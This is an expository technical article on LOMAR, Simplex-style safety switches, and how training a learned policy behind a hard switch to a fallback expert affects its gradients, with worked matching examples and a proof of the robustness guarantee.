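# Differentiable switching between a learned policy and a fallback expert during training

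## A learned policy with an expert to fall back on

Differentiable switching is a technique for training a learned policy that will share control with a trusted fallback. The learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers θ (its parameters) come from training on past cases. The fallback is an expert, a fixed algorithm or controller that people understand well enough to rely on. At each step the policy proposes an action, and a switch either carries it out or overrides it with the expert's action. In a working system the switch is normally hard, meaning that a yes-or-no condition decides which action is taken. In *Learning for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching with Robustness Guarantees*, Li, Yang and Ren (2023) replaced that condition during training with a soft switch, a probability that varies smoothly. Their algorithm, LOMAR, assigns items that arrive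 one at a time.

Their measurements also show why a fallback is useful. On 1,000 test problems built from film ratings, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) collected an average reward of 12.909, close to the 13.209 possible with perfect foresight. A simple hand-written rule averaged 11.000. But on its worst problem, the learned policy collected only 54% of the best possible reward, while the simple rule never fell below 72%. Ordinary training doesn't rule out results below 54% on problems outside this sample.

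More testing narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) attributes the remaining gap to open environments, shifts in the data, uncertain perception and incomplete models. It recommends checks that run while the system operates.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers of aircraft and medical devices have long had to use components they cannot verify. In 2001 Lui Sha described a general remedy, the Simplex architecture. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

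Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast program with a time limit and let it reorder the list but not alter its contents. They then check the output in a single pass. If the output is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list. The combined system sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and it never takes much longer than the slow program would alone.

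Control of a moving machine is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore tests the state that would follow the command. The system may carry out a doubtful command as long as the simple controller could still recover afterwards. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex, optimised normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise.

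*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the usual names for the architecture's three parts. The advanced controller (the learned policy) performs well but has no certificate of safety, while the baseline controller (the expert) has one. The decision module (the hard switch) monitors the advanced controller's proposed actions and hands control to the baseline controller when an action would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the baseline controller cannot guarantee safety.

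Phan and colleagues illustrate the switching rule with a rover whose baseline controller only brakes. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a$, the rover needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. If $a$ is 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 4.5 metres from 3 metres per second. With an obstacle 3 metres away, it can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. The decision module must intervene while the rover can still stop in time, so the switching condition depends on what the expert could still do later, as well as on whether anything has gone wrong yet.

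*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern to a wheeled robot meant for jobs such as parcel delivery. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and the experts were two versions of a standard path-following algorithm. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot strayed by at most 0.41 metres. The experts took over about once per run, for at most about a second, not counting activations at the start and end of the track.

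That record depended on how far ahead the decision module looked. In tests with steering faults injected on circular tracks, when the module looked one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, the real robot broke the 1-metre limit in every configuration, once by more than 10 metres. When the module looked fifteen periods ahead, the robot always stayed within the limit. One period had been enough in a simulation whose dynamics matched the model exactly, so the problem was the model of the robot.

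Overrides also reduce performance. In an earlier simulation, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tested a reinforcement-learning controller on a track with square corners. Alone, the controller strayed 1.375 metres from the path. With a Simplex switch, it strayed 0.708 metres, but its average speed dropped from 0.73 to 0.49 metres per second, about the speed of the cautious expert. The networks in both robot studies learned from recorded driving data, with no decision module in the loop.

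### Online bipartite matching

LOMAR applies the same pattern to online bipartite matching, a problem that involves no physics. One set of items is fixed from the start, and a second set arrives one by one. For example, the task may be to match advertisers to page views, workers to tasks, or films to users. Each fixed item $u$ has a capacity $c_u$, the number of arrivals it can take. When an arrival $v$ appears, the algorithm receives a weight $w_{uv}$ for each fixed item, which is the reward for pairing the two. It must then match the arrival to one fixed item with room left or skip it, and it cannot revise the choice later. This version of the problem is called "edge-weighted" because the reward may differ from pair to pair.

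Alomrani, Moravej and Khalil (2021) note in *Deep Policies for Online Bipartite Matching* that a computer can find the best matching efficiently if it has the whole list of arrivals. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing what will arrive next. The simplest expert is the greedy algorithm, which ignores the future and gives each arrival to the available fixed item with the highest weight.

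An example with two fixed items, A and B, each with a capacity of one, is enough to show where the greedy algorithm goes wrong. Matching the first arrival to A is worth 3, and matching it to B is worth 2. The algorithm has to place the first arrival without knowing which of two forms the second will take.

| Item given to the first arrival | Total if the second is worth 5 to A, 1 to B | Total if the second is worth 1 to A, 1 to B |
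|---|---|---|
| A (greedy) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| B | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Keeping A free gains a lot in one future and loses a little in the other. If the two futures are equally likely, choosing B yields 5 on average, compared with 4 for greedy. A policy trained on past instances can learn patterns like this. In an example from Alomrani and colleagues with three fixed items and three arrivals, greedy collects 7, their learned policy 18 and the best possible matching 22. Across a variety of datasets, their models improved matching quality by 3 to 10% on average. Their method has no theoretical guarantee, and LOMAR starts from their network design.

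### Competitive ratio and LOMAR's objective

Theorists measure an online algorithm's worst case by its competitive ratio. This is the algorithm's reward divided by that of a benchmark, usually the best matching in hindsight, on the instance where the fraction is smallest. If the table contained every possible instance, the ratio would be 4/7 (about 0.57) for greedy and 3/4 for the rule "give the first arrival to B".

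The worst-case ratio for edge-weighted matching is zero. Consider one fixed item with a capacity of one, and a first arrival worth 1. If a deterministic algorithm accepts it, an adversary can send a second arrival worth a million. If the algorithm declines, the adversary sends nothing more and the algorithm earns no reward. Randomising does not help, since *Online Matching Meets Sampling Without Replacement* (2024) cites a proof that no online algorithm achieves a non-trivial worst-case ratio.

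Positive guarantees need an extra assumption. If the largest weight for each fixed item is at most $k$ times the smallest, greedy achieves at least $1/(1+k)$ of the optimum, which is one sixth for weights between 1 and 5. If the arrivals come in random order, the best achievable ratio is $1/e$, about 0.37. A third option is to assume free disposal, which lets a fixed item accept more arrivals than its capacity and count only the most valuable ones. This suits display advertising, where an advertiser does not mind extra impressions. Greedy then guarantees half the optimum, and *Online Edge-Weighted Matching Beyond 0.55* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, November 2026) raised the best known guarantee to 0.556 for items that each count a single arrival. The main version of LOMAR does not assume free disposal, so an early mistake can use up capacity permanently.

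Since the hindsight optimum is such a severe benchmark, Li and colleagues measure robustness against the expert instead. Write $R(G)$ for the total reward of the combined system on an instance $G$, and $R^{\pi}(G)$ for the reward that the expert, which they denote π, would have collected alone. The system is ρ-competitive against the expert if, on every instance,

$$R(G) \ge \rho\,R^{\pi}(G) - B.$$

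The robustness level ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the expert's reward that the system must earn. The slack $B \ge 0$ is a fixed amount by which it may fall short of that fraction. In the two-item example, the greedy expert earns 4 in either future, so with ρ = 0.8 and no slack the system must earn at least 3.2. Giving the first arrival to item B earns more on average but breaks this rule, because it might earn only 3. An operator can permit that choice by weakening the guarantee, either by lowering ρ to 0.7, which reduces the minimum to 2.8, or by keeping ρ at 0.8 and allowing a slack of 0.5, which reduces it to 2.7.

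LOMAR's aim is to earn as much as possible on average while respecting that floor:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_G\,[R(G)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(G) \ge \rho R^{\pi}(G) - B \ \text{ for every } G.$$

The average is over an unknown distribution of instances, represented by training samples, but the constraint applies to each instance separately, including ones unlike anything in the training data. This makes it far stricter than a floor on average reward, which a system could meet by doing very well on common instances and terribly on rare ones. LOMAR enforces the constraint with a hard switch that compares rewards so far and reserves enough for whatever the expert might still gain. The combined system inherits a guarantee against the hindsight optimum only if the expert has one. If the expert guarantees a fraction λ of that optimum, the combined system guarantees a fraction ρλ, less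 the slack.

### How a policy learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the system has observed so far. A trajectory is one complete run, here the sequence of choices from the first arrival to the last. The return is the total reward of that run. Training adjusts θ to raise the average return.

For each available fixed item, LOMAR's network takes the weight on offer and a summary of the history, such as the item's average weight so far, and outputs a threshold. The item's score is the weight minus the threshold, and skipping has a score of 0. One can read the threshold as the value of saving the item's capacity for later. At the first arrival in the example, a threshold of 4 for A and 1 for B would give scores of −1 and 1, so B would score highest even though A has the higher weight.

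Taking the option with the highest score is the argmax operation. It suits a finished system and is awkward for training, because small changes in the scores usually change nothing. If B's score rises from 1 to 1.1, argmax picks B exactly as before, and the derivative of the outcome with respect to the score is zero. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities instead:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

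The scores 1 for B, 0 for skipping and −1 for A become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising B's score to 1.1 now raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.69, so training has a gradient to follow. The temperature, a positive number that divides every score before exponentiation, controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest score. At a temperature of 10 the probabilities are nearly equal (0.37, 0.33 and 0.30), and at 0.1 the probability of B exceeds 0.999.

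Once choices are random, the average return $J(\theta)$ is a sum over trajectories τ of each one's probability times its return $R(\tau)$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a trajectory's probability splits into one term per choice. The terms for the arrivals themselves drop out, since θ has no influence on who arrives. What remains is the policy gradient that Li and colleagues take from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams, known as REINFORCE:

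$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{v}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_v \mid I_v)\Big].$$

$x_v$ is the choice made at arrival $v$, and $I_v$ is the information available then. The name "score-function gradient" comes from statistics, where the derivative of a log-probability is called the score function, and is unrelated to the items' scores. A program runs the policy several times, averages the bracketed quantity, and moves θ a small step in the direction of that average. The formula doesn't differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from any process that returns a number.

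This example works through a single update on the first future in the table. The first arrival can go to either A or B, and the policy has one parameter, θ, which is the score of B. The score of A is fixed at 0. At θ = 0, each choice has a probability of one half, and the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for choosing B and −0.5 for choosing A. If the policy draws B, the return is 7 and the gradient estimate is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 0.35 and the probability of B rises to 0.59. If the policy draws A, the return is 4, the gradient estimate is −2, and the probability of B falls to 0.45. This makes the better choice less likely, because any positive return reinforces the choice that preceded it. The average of the two estimates, 0.75, equals the true gradient.

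Alomrani and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, a running average of past returns. With a baseline of 5.5, halfway between 4 and 7, the estimate is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 after drawing B and (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 0.75 after drawing A, so both draws now increase θ by the same amount.

The calculation assumes that the system carries out the choice the policy drew. A hard switch with ρ = 0.8 must refuse B at the first arrival, because the second future might follow. If the policy draws B, the system carries out the expert's choice of A instead, so the return of 4 comes from a choice the policy didn't make. Training without the switch ensures that the return comes from the policy's own choice, but the policy then learns to give the first arrival to B, which the deployed system will not do. The problem is how to train a policy that will sometimes be overruled.

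## The hard switch: when the expert takes over

Training a policy that can be overruled requires knowing exactly when the system overrules it. LOMAR's switch compares the system's reward with the reward the expert would have collected alone, so the expert keeps running virtually even while the policy is in control. The algorithm works out what the expert would have done with every arrival so far and records those matches and their rewards separately.

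### The deployment algorithm

For each arrival $v$, the algorithm goes through the following steps.

1. It runs the expert, which returns an action $x^\pi_v$ (a fixed item or a skip). It adds this match and its reward to the virtual record.
2. It gives every fixed item $u$ a score, $s_u = w_{uv} - h_\theta(I_u, w_{uv})$. Here $h_\theta$ is the threshold from the network, and $I_u$ is the item's history in the real system.
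3. It picks the proposal $\tilde x_v$, which is the highest-scoring item that still has room, or a skip if every such item scores below 0.
4. It computes the switching margin. If the margin is zero or more, the system carries out the proposal.
5. If the margin is negative, the system carries out the expert's action instead, provided that the expert's item still has room in the real system.
6. If the expert's item is full, the system skips the arrival.
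7. It adds the action carried out, and its reward, to the real record.

Step 6 has no counterpart in the Simplex designs, because their baseline controller takes over from the machine's actual state. LOMAR's expert instead continues from the state it would have reached if it had made every decision itself. Once the system has carried out a few of the learned policy's proposals, its actual state differs from the expert's, and the expert may choose an item that the system has already used up.

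The algorithm tests only the policy's top choice. If it rejects that choice, it doesn't try the runner-up or ask the expert for a new action that suits the real state. A skip in step 6 can therefore waste an arrival that another free item could have taken, but the guarantee still holds, as the proof below shows.

### The switching condition

The obvious test checks whether the system's reward so far, counting the proposal, is at least ρ times the expert's reward so far, minus the slack, but this test can fail in online matching. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work on "conservative" learning, which explores new actions while limiting losses against an existing policy, uses tests of this kind.

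Suppose items A and B each have a capacity of one, no weight exceeds 5, ρ is 0.6 and the slack is zero. The first arrival is worth 3 at A and 2 at B. The expert takes A, and the policy proposes B. The simple test accepts the proposal because 2 is more than 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second arrival is worth 5 at B and 0 at A. The expert still has B free and reaches a total of 8, so the system needs 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. It has only 2 and can't gain any more because B is full.

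The simple test overlooked the capacity that the expert had left. LOMAR adds a reserve for it, and the switching margin becomes

$$R_{\text{diff}} = R_{v-1} + w_{\tilde x_v v} + B - \rho\Big(R^\pi_v + \sum_{u}\big(n_u + \mathbb{1}[u=\tilde x_v] - n^\pi_u\big)^+ w_u^{\max}\Big).$$

The system follows the policy when $R_{\text{diff}} \ge 0$. The table defines each symbol and gives its value at the first arrival in the example.

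| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{v-1}$ | Reward the system has earned before this arrival | 0 |
| $w_{\tilde x_v v}$ | Reward from the proposal (0 for a skip) | 2 |
| $B$ | Slack | 0 |
| $\rho$ | Robustness level | 0.6 |
| $R^\pi_v$ | Expert's virtual reward, including this arrival | 3 |
| $n_u$ | Arrivals the system has matched to $u$ before this one | A: 0, B: 0 |
| $\mathbb{1}[u=\tilde x_v]$ | 1 if $u$ is the proposed item, otherwise 0 | A: 0, B: 1 |
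| $n^\pi_u$ | Arrivals the expert has virtually matched to $u$, including this one | A: 1, B: 0 |
| $(\cdot)^+$ | The number in brackets, or 0 if it is negative | A: 0, B: 1 |
| $w_u^{\max}$ | Largest reward any arrival can bring at $u$ | 5 |

The sum is the reserve. If the system would have matched more arrivals to an item than the expert has, the reserve includes the value the expert would gain by filling each of those extra places with an arrival of the highest possible value. An item adds nothing if the system has used it less than the expert has, because the system can still fill those places itself.

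In the example, the reserve is 5 for item B and nothing for item A. At ρ = 0.6, the margin is 2 − 0.6 × (3 + 5) = −2.8, so the switch rejects the proposal and the system takes A. If the second arrival then comes as before, the policy can propose B and the system finishes with 8. At ρ = 0.2, the margin is 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.4, so the switch accepts the proposal. Even if the expert goes on to collect 8, the system needs only 1.6 and already has 2. The margin is zero at ρ = 0.25. Allowing the proposal at ρ = 0.6 would require a slack of 2.8.

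(The condition as displayed in the LOMAR paper lacks the plus sign between $R^\pi_v$ and the sum. The paper's definition of $R_{\text{diff}}$ and its proof both have it. Without it, the formula would multiply the expert's reward by the reserve.)

The reserve is exact in this example, because the second arrival can be worth 5 at B. In general it is cautious, because it allows for a top-value arrival for every extra place, however rare such arrivals are. It also applies in full at the last arrival, when the expert can no longer use its spare capacity. Computing the reserve requires knowing $w_u^{\max}$, the largest possible weight. If it is unknown, Li and colleagues set it to infinity, and the system can then never use more of any item than the expert has used. In the example, the switch would then refuse B at every ρ above zero.

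At ρ = 1 with no slack, the policy has almost no freedom, because matching an arrival to an item that the expert has not used adds at least as much to the reserve as to the reward. At ρ = 0, the margin can't be negative, so the switch accepts everything.

### Why the guarantee holds

The theorem states that the system's final reward is at least ρ times the expert's, less the slack, for any expert and any sequence of arrivals. The proof is an induction on the following inequality, in which both records now include arrival $v$:

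$$R_v + B \ \ge\ \rho\Big(R^\pi_v + \sum_u (n_{u,v} - n^\pi_{u,v})^+ w_u^{\max}\Big).$$

Before the first arrival, every reward and count is zero, and the inequality holds because $B \ge 0$. Suppose it holds before arrival $v$. There are three possible outcomes.

If the system carries out the proposal, the inequality holds afterwards because it is the very condition that the switch tested.

If the system carries out the expert's action, both records gain the same match. The reserve doesn't change. The left side rises by the reward $w$ of that match and the right side by $\rho w$, which is no larger because ρ is at most 1. (If the expert's action is to skip, neither side changes.)

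In the last outcome, the system skips the arrival because the item the expert chose is full. The expert still had room at that item, so the system had matched more arrivals to it than the expert had, and the reserve already contained at least one $w_u^{\max}$ for it. When the expert makes this match, its reward rises by $w$ and the reserve falls by $w_u^{\max}$, which is at least as large. The right side can't increase, so the inequality still holds.

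The reserve is at least zero after the last arrival, so we can drop it from the right side to get the guarantee $R + B \ge \rho R^\pi$.

The example with ρ = 0.2 shows the last case. The system has matched the first arrival to B, with a margin of 0.4. When the arrival worth 5 at B appears, the expert's reward rises from 3 to 8, the reserve falls from 5 to 0, and the margin stays at 0.4. If that arrival had been worth only 1 at B, the expert's reward would have risen to 4 and the margin to 1.2.

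The argument doesn't refer to the network, so the guarantee is the same for a well-trained policy, a badly trained one and one with random parameters. The guarantee does depend on the weight limits. At ρ = 0.2, if an arrival worth 10 at B came after the system had used B, the expert's total would be 13 and the required reward 2.6, more than the 2 the system has.

With free disposal, where only an item's $c_u$ most valuable matches count, the expert's action is always available, but the system can lose a lead when later arrivals push out the matches that produced it. LOMAR therefore bases the reserve on the values of the matches. For each item, it sorts the counted matches from least to most valuable, in both the system's real record and the expert's virtual one, and writes zeros for empty places. It subtracts the expert's list from the system's place by place and keeps a running total of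 the differences. The item's reserve is the highest running total, or zero if none is positive.

In the two-item example, B holds a match worth 2 in the real record and nothing in the virtual one, so the reserve is 2 instead of 5. The worst future is a second arrival worth 2 at B, which raises the expert's total to 5 and adds nothing to the system's. At ρ = 0.6 the margin is 2 − 0.6 × (3 + 2) = −1, so the switch still rejects the proposal. It would accept the proposal at any ρ up to 0.4, compared with 0.25 without free disposal.

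The running total matters for items that can hold several matches. Suppose the system holds matches worth 1 and 5 at an item and the expert holds 2 and 3. The differences are −1 and 2, and the running totals are −1 and 1. The reserve is 1 because new arrivals can push out the system's 5 only after its 1, and replacing the 1 helps the system.

### What the guarantee costs a perfect policy

A guarantee of this kind can also restrict a policy that is right. Researchers who study online algorithms with advice measure this using consistency, the fraction of the best possible reward that an algorithm secures when the advice is perfect, and robustness, the fraction it secures however bad the advice is. *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2024) states that LOMAR has a consistency of 1 − ρ and a robustness of ρβ, where β is the expert's competitive ratio.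 On this account, LOMAR can make full use of a perfect policy only at ρ = 0, where it has no protection against a bad one.

They introduce these figures with "one can see" and give no proof. Applying LOMAR's condition directly gives a different answer, which depends on the weights.

If a single item has a capacity of one, and the first arrival is worth 1 and the second is worth 5, a greedy expert takes the first. A perfect policy proposes to skip it and wait. With no slack, the margin for skipping is 0 − ρ × 1, which is negative for every ρ above zero, so the switch overrides the policy. The item is then full when the second arrival comes, and the system earns 1 out of a possible 5. At ρ = 0.1, a consistency of 1 − ρ would mean at least 90% of the optimum, but the system gets 20%, and a smaller share if the first arrival is worth less. For edge-weighted matching, the objection is therefore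 correct and even understates the loss.

A better switch would not help, because any algorithm that respects the constraint with no slack has to take the first arrival. If it skipped that arrival and no other came, it would earn nothing while the expert earned 1, which breaks the guarantee at any positive ρ. Slack makes waiting possible. At ρ = 0.1, a slack of 0.1 raises the margin to zero, and the perfect policy earns its 5.

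The claim is too pessimistic for the setting that Choo and colleagues study, unweighted matching, in which every permitted match is worth 1 and every item has a capacity of one. With perfect foresight, a policy can build a largest possible matching that, at every step, contains as many matches as any algorithm could have made by then. Its reward is never below the expert's, and never below the reserve, since the reserve is 1 for each item that the system has used and the expert has not. The policy's reward is therefore at least half the sum of the expert's reward and the reserve, so every proposal passes at any ρ up to 0.5.

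Choo and colleagues also prove that when an adversary chooses the order of arrivals, no algorithm can have a consistency of 1 and a robustness above one half. In their construction, each arrival in the first half of the sequence can go to either of two items. Each arrival in the second half can go to only one item, and the first half doesn't reveal which items those will be. To match everyone when the advice is right, an algorithm has to keep free exactly the items that the advice names. If the advice is wrong, the later arrivals can't use those items, and half of the matches are lost. LOMAR at ρ = 0.5 stays within this limit, because its robustness is at most half of the expert's ratio.

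However, Li and colleagues designed LOMAR for high average reward with a guaranteed floor, not for consistency. A trap like the single-item example ruins the consistency figure even if it never arises in practice, but it lowers the average only in proportion to how often it occurs. Li and colleagues don't establish how far the switch can lower the system's average reward below what the policy would earn alone, so the evidence for LOMAR's average performance comes from experiments.

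### Later work on matching with advice

Three of LOMAR's designers and Adam Wierman pursued the same aim in a related problem in *Online Budgeted Matching with General Bids* (Yang and colleagues, 2024). In this problem, each match uses up part of an item's budget and earns a reward equal to the amount used. They proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − κ of the hindsight optimum, where κ is the largest share of a budget that one match can use. Their learning-based algorithm, LOBM, improves average performance and keeps a guaranteed competitive ratio against that optimum, whereas LOMAR's basic guarantee is relative to an expert.

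Most of the other progress has come from changing the assumptions. If arrivals come in random order, an algorithm can use the early ones to check the advice. Choo and colleagues do this for unweighted matching, with a forecast of how many arrivals of each type will come. Their algorithm follows the forecast while checking it against the early arrivals, then either continues or switches to an algorithm that ignores advice. Burathep, Erlebach and Moses (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Matching in the Random Arrival Order Model*, found that the original proof relied on the unstated assumption that the best matching includes every arrival. Their version needs only a forecast in which some fixed fraction of the arrivals can be matched. As the number of arrivals grows, its consistency approaches 1 and its robustness approaches 0.696, the best known ratio without advice.

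Other work keeps the adversarial order but lets the algorithm divide an arrival among several items. The usual baseline is a coin flip that follows the advice for the whole run with some probability and otherwise ignores it. *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching* (Choo, Jin and Shin, 2025) gave the first algorithm that beats the coin flip at every robustness level when the reward depends only on the fixed item. *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Online Bipartite Allocation with Multiple Stages* (Lindermayr, Megow and Paul, 2026) then improved the consistency to $1 + R + \ln(1-R)$ at robustness $R$. At a robustness of 0.33, the coin flip has a consistency of about 0.81, the 2025 algorithm 0.89 and the 2026 algorithm 0.93.

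These gains do not extend to edge-weighted matching, where the reward depends on which pair is matched. Lindermayr and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Billy Jin and Will Ma that the coin flip is optimal in this setting when the arrivals come in two batches. Whether more batches allow anything better is an open question.

The result closest to LOMAR's own problem assumes that arrivals come in random order. In *Constrained Online Selection with Predictions*, Beyhaghi, He and Musco (2026) give an algorithm that starts with a forecast of every weight and follows the matching that would be best if the forecast were true. It switches when an arrival's weight differs from its forecast by more than about 76% of the true value. A worst-case algorithm then handles all later arrivals without using the forecast. LOMAR, in contrast, chooses between the policy and the expert at every arrival, so it can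 return control to the policy.

The arrival that triggers the switch needs separate treatment because it may be the most valuable of all. Worst-case algorithms for random order typically reject early arrivals while learning what a good one looks like, so an algorithm that started with this arrival would always reject it. Beyhaghi and colleagues therefore take the best available match for it with a probability of about 0.27. Their algorithm achieves at least $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the optimum when no forecast is wrong by more than a fraction ε, which is 82% for errors of up to 10%. However bad the forecast, it achieves at least $1/(2(e+1))$, or about 13%. It is the first algorithm for edge-weighted matching in random order to combine full consistency with a fixed level of robustness.

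The 82% holds for every order of arrival, because errors that small never trigger the switch. The 13% is only an average over the possible orders and the algorithm's own random choices, so individual runs can go badly. Suppose the forecast predicts one very valuable arrival, and the algorithm turns down all the others while it waits. If that arrival comes last and proves almost worthless, the run earns almost nothing. LOMAR's constraint, with no slack and a positive ρ, rules out such a run whenever the expert would have earned a substantial reward.

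## Why a policy learns little behind a hard switch

The switch can be added at deployment, after the policy has trained without it, or it can be in place from the start of training. Li and colleagues see problems with both options. A policy trained without the switch is trained for a different system from the one that will be deployed. With a hard switch in place, the expert makes nearly all the early decisions, so the policy gets little feedback on its own decisions. They also describe the hard switch as non-differentiable, which is a separate problem that affects only some training methods.

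### Training without the switch

Li and colleagues call the first problem a training-testing mismatch. An override discards the policy's proposal and leaves the system in a state the policy would not have reached and may not have learned to handle.

In the two-item example, a policy trained alone proposes B for the first arrival. At ρ = 0.6 the switch rejects B, and the system takes A for a reward of 3. The second arrival is worth 5 at A and 1 at B, but only B is still free. The policy encountered this situation mainly in early training, before it settled on B for the first arrival, so its threshold for B may be badly wrong here. If the threshold is above 1, the policy proposes to skip the second arrival. The switch accepts because 3 exceeds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the system finishes with 3. The expert alone would have earned 4, and the policy alone 7.

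Robots show the same problem. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, flew a small drone with a safety filter, a switch that changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing control to an expert. A controller trained without the filter followed its course poorly once they added it, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately. They also describe "chattering", where a controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter stops it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robot policies for a competitive game, describes it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policies then learn to avoid needless overrides.

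### Training behind the switch

Training with the switch in place removes the mismatch but makes it hard for the policy to start learning. An untrained policy proposes almost random actions, and the switch rejects nearly all of them. The system still earns a good reward, but it would have earned the same reward whatever the policy had proposed. Li and colleagues call this a "gridlock".

The policy gradient shows exactly what goes missing. At one arrival, let $p_\theta(a)$ be the probability that the policy proposes action $a$. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected total reward if the system carries out $a$ and then continues as usual, and let $e$ be the expert's action (or a skip, if the expert's item is full). An accepted proposal leads to $Q(a)$ and a rejected one to $Q(e)$, so this arrival contributes

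$$g = \sum_{a\ \text{accepted}} Q(a)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(a) \;+\; Q(e)\sum_{a\ \text{rejected}} \nabla_\theta p_\theta(a)$$

to the expected gradient. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the second sum is minus the same sum over the accepted proposals. This gives

$$g = \sum_{a\ \text{accepted}} \big[Q(a) - Q(e)\big]\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(a).$$

The expected gradient at an arrival is a sum over only the proposals the switch accepts, each compared with the expert's action. If the switch rejects every proposal the policy might make, the sum is empty and the expected gradient is exactly zero. A proposal that matches the expert's action also adds nothing to the sum.

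Individual gradient estimates are still nonzero. Suppose the policy draws A or B with equal probability and the switch replaces B with A. The return is 4 in both cases, so the gradient estimate is 4 × 0.5 = 2 after drawing B and −2 after drawing A. The two cancel on average, but each update moves θ in a random direction. A baseline of 4 would remove this noise by making both estimates zero, but the policy would still learn nothing about which action is better.

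The policy still gets some gradient signal if some of its proposals pass the switch. Suppose one proposal passes and leads to a total reward of 7, while all the others fail and lead to the expert's 4. If the policy makes the good proposal with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that proposal's score is $3p(1-p)$, which is 0.75 when $p$ is one half but only about 0.03 when $p$ is 1%. When $p$ is 1%, one run in a hundred gives a gradient estimate of 6.93 and the others give −0.04. A batch of ten runs doesn't include the good proposal about 90% of the time, and the update then makes that proposal slightly less likely.

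Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, observed a related failure when they used REINFORCE to train bidders in simulated auctions. Bids below 5 lost and earned nothing. The bidders started at around 10, so they won at first. At one low learning rate, the reward rose briefly in all three runs and then fell to nearly zero, with or without a baseline. The updates had pushed the bids below the threshold, where every bid has the same result. When Kumar and colleagues limited the size of each update, REINFORCE kept earning high rewards in every run, although the threshold was just as sharp.

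### Which methods the jump itself stops

A hard switch jumps from 0 (follow the expert) to 1 (follow the policy) when the switching margin crosses zero. Its slope with respect to the margin is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself. Backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation used to train neural networks, multiplies any gradient that passes through the switch by this slope. That gradient is therefore zero, even when a small change to the policy's proposal would have made the switch select it.

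*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) illustrates this with a step function and random noise. In a simple version, a system draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the reward is 1 if $x$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0, raising θ increases the average reward at a rate of about 0.40. But the derivative of each sample's reward is zero, and because these derivatives don't vary, the wrong estimate looks reliable. REINFORCE instead multiplies each reward by the derivative of the log-probability, which here is $x$, and these products average to the correct 0.40.

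Smoothing the step doesn't solve the problem if the slope stays very steep. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a steep S-shaped curve. The curve has a derivative everywhere, but nearly all of its rise happens within a narrow band that a small batch of samples can miss.

LOMAR trains its policy with REINFORCE, which doesn't need the derivative of the switch, so the jump alone would not prevent the policy from learning. The stronger reason to replace the hard switch is that it accepts too few of the policy's proposals.

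Other methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from the state and the proposed action, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises this prediction. This avoids differentiating the switch, but all rejected proposals at a given step have the same return, so an accurate critic is flat across them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with safeguards that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. It compared backpropagating through the safeguard with treating it as part of the environment. With a critic of this kind, several backpropagation runs failed to converge on the harder tasks, while training that treated the safeguard as part of the environment did not have this problem. The paper's explanation for why the second approach avoided the problem is that a real critic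 is never accurate enough to be perfectly flat. With stochastic policies and a critic that evaluates only states, the two approaches produced identical updates.

Switching to an expert gives the policy even less gradient information than replacing its proposal with the closest safe action. The closest safe action can still shift when the proposal changes, but the expert's action doesn't depend on the proposal at all.

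### When training behind a hard switch works

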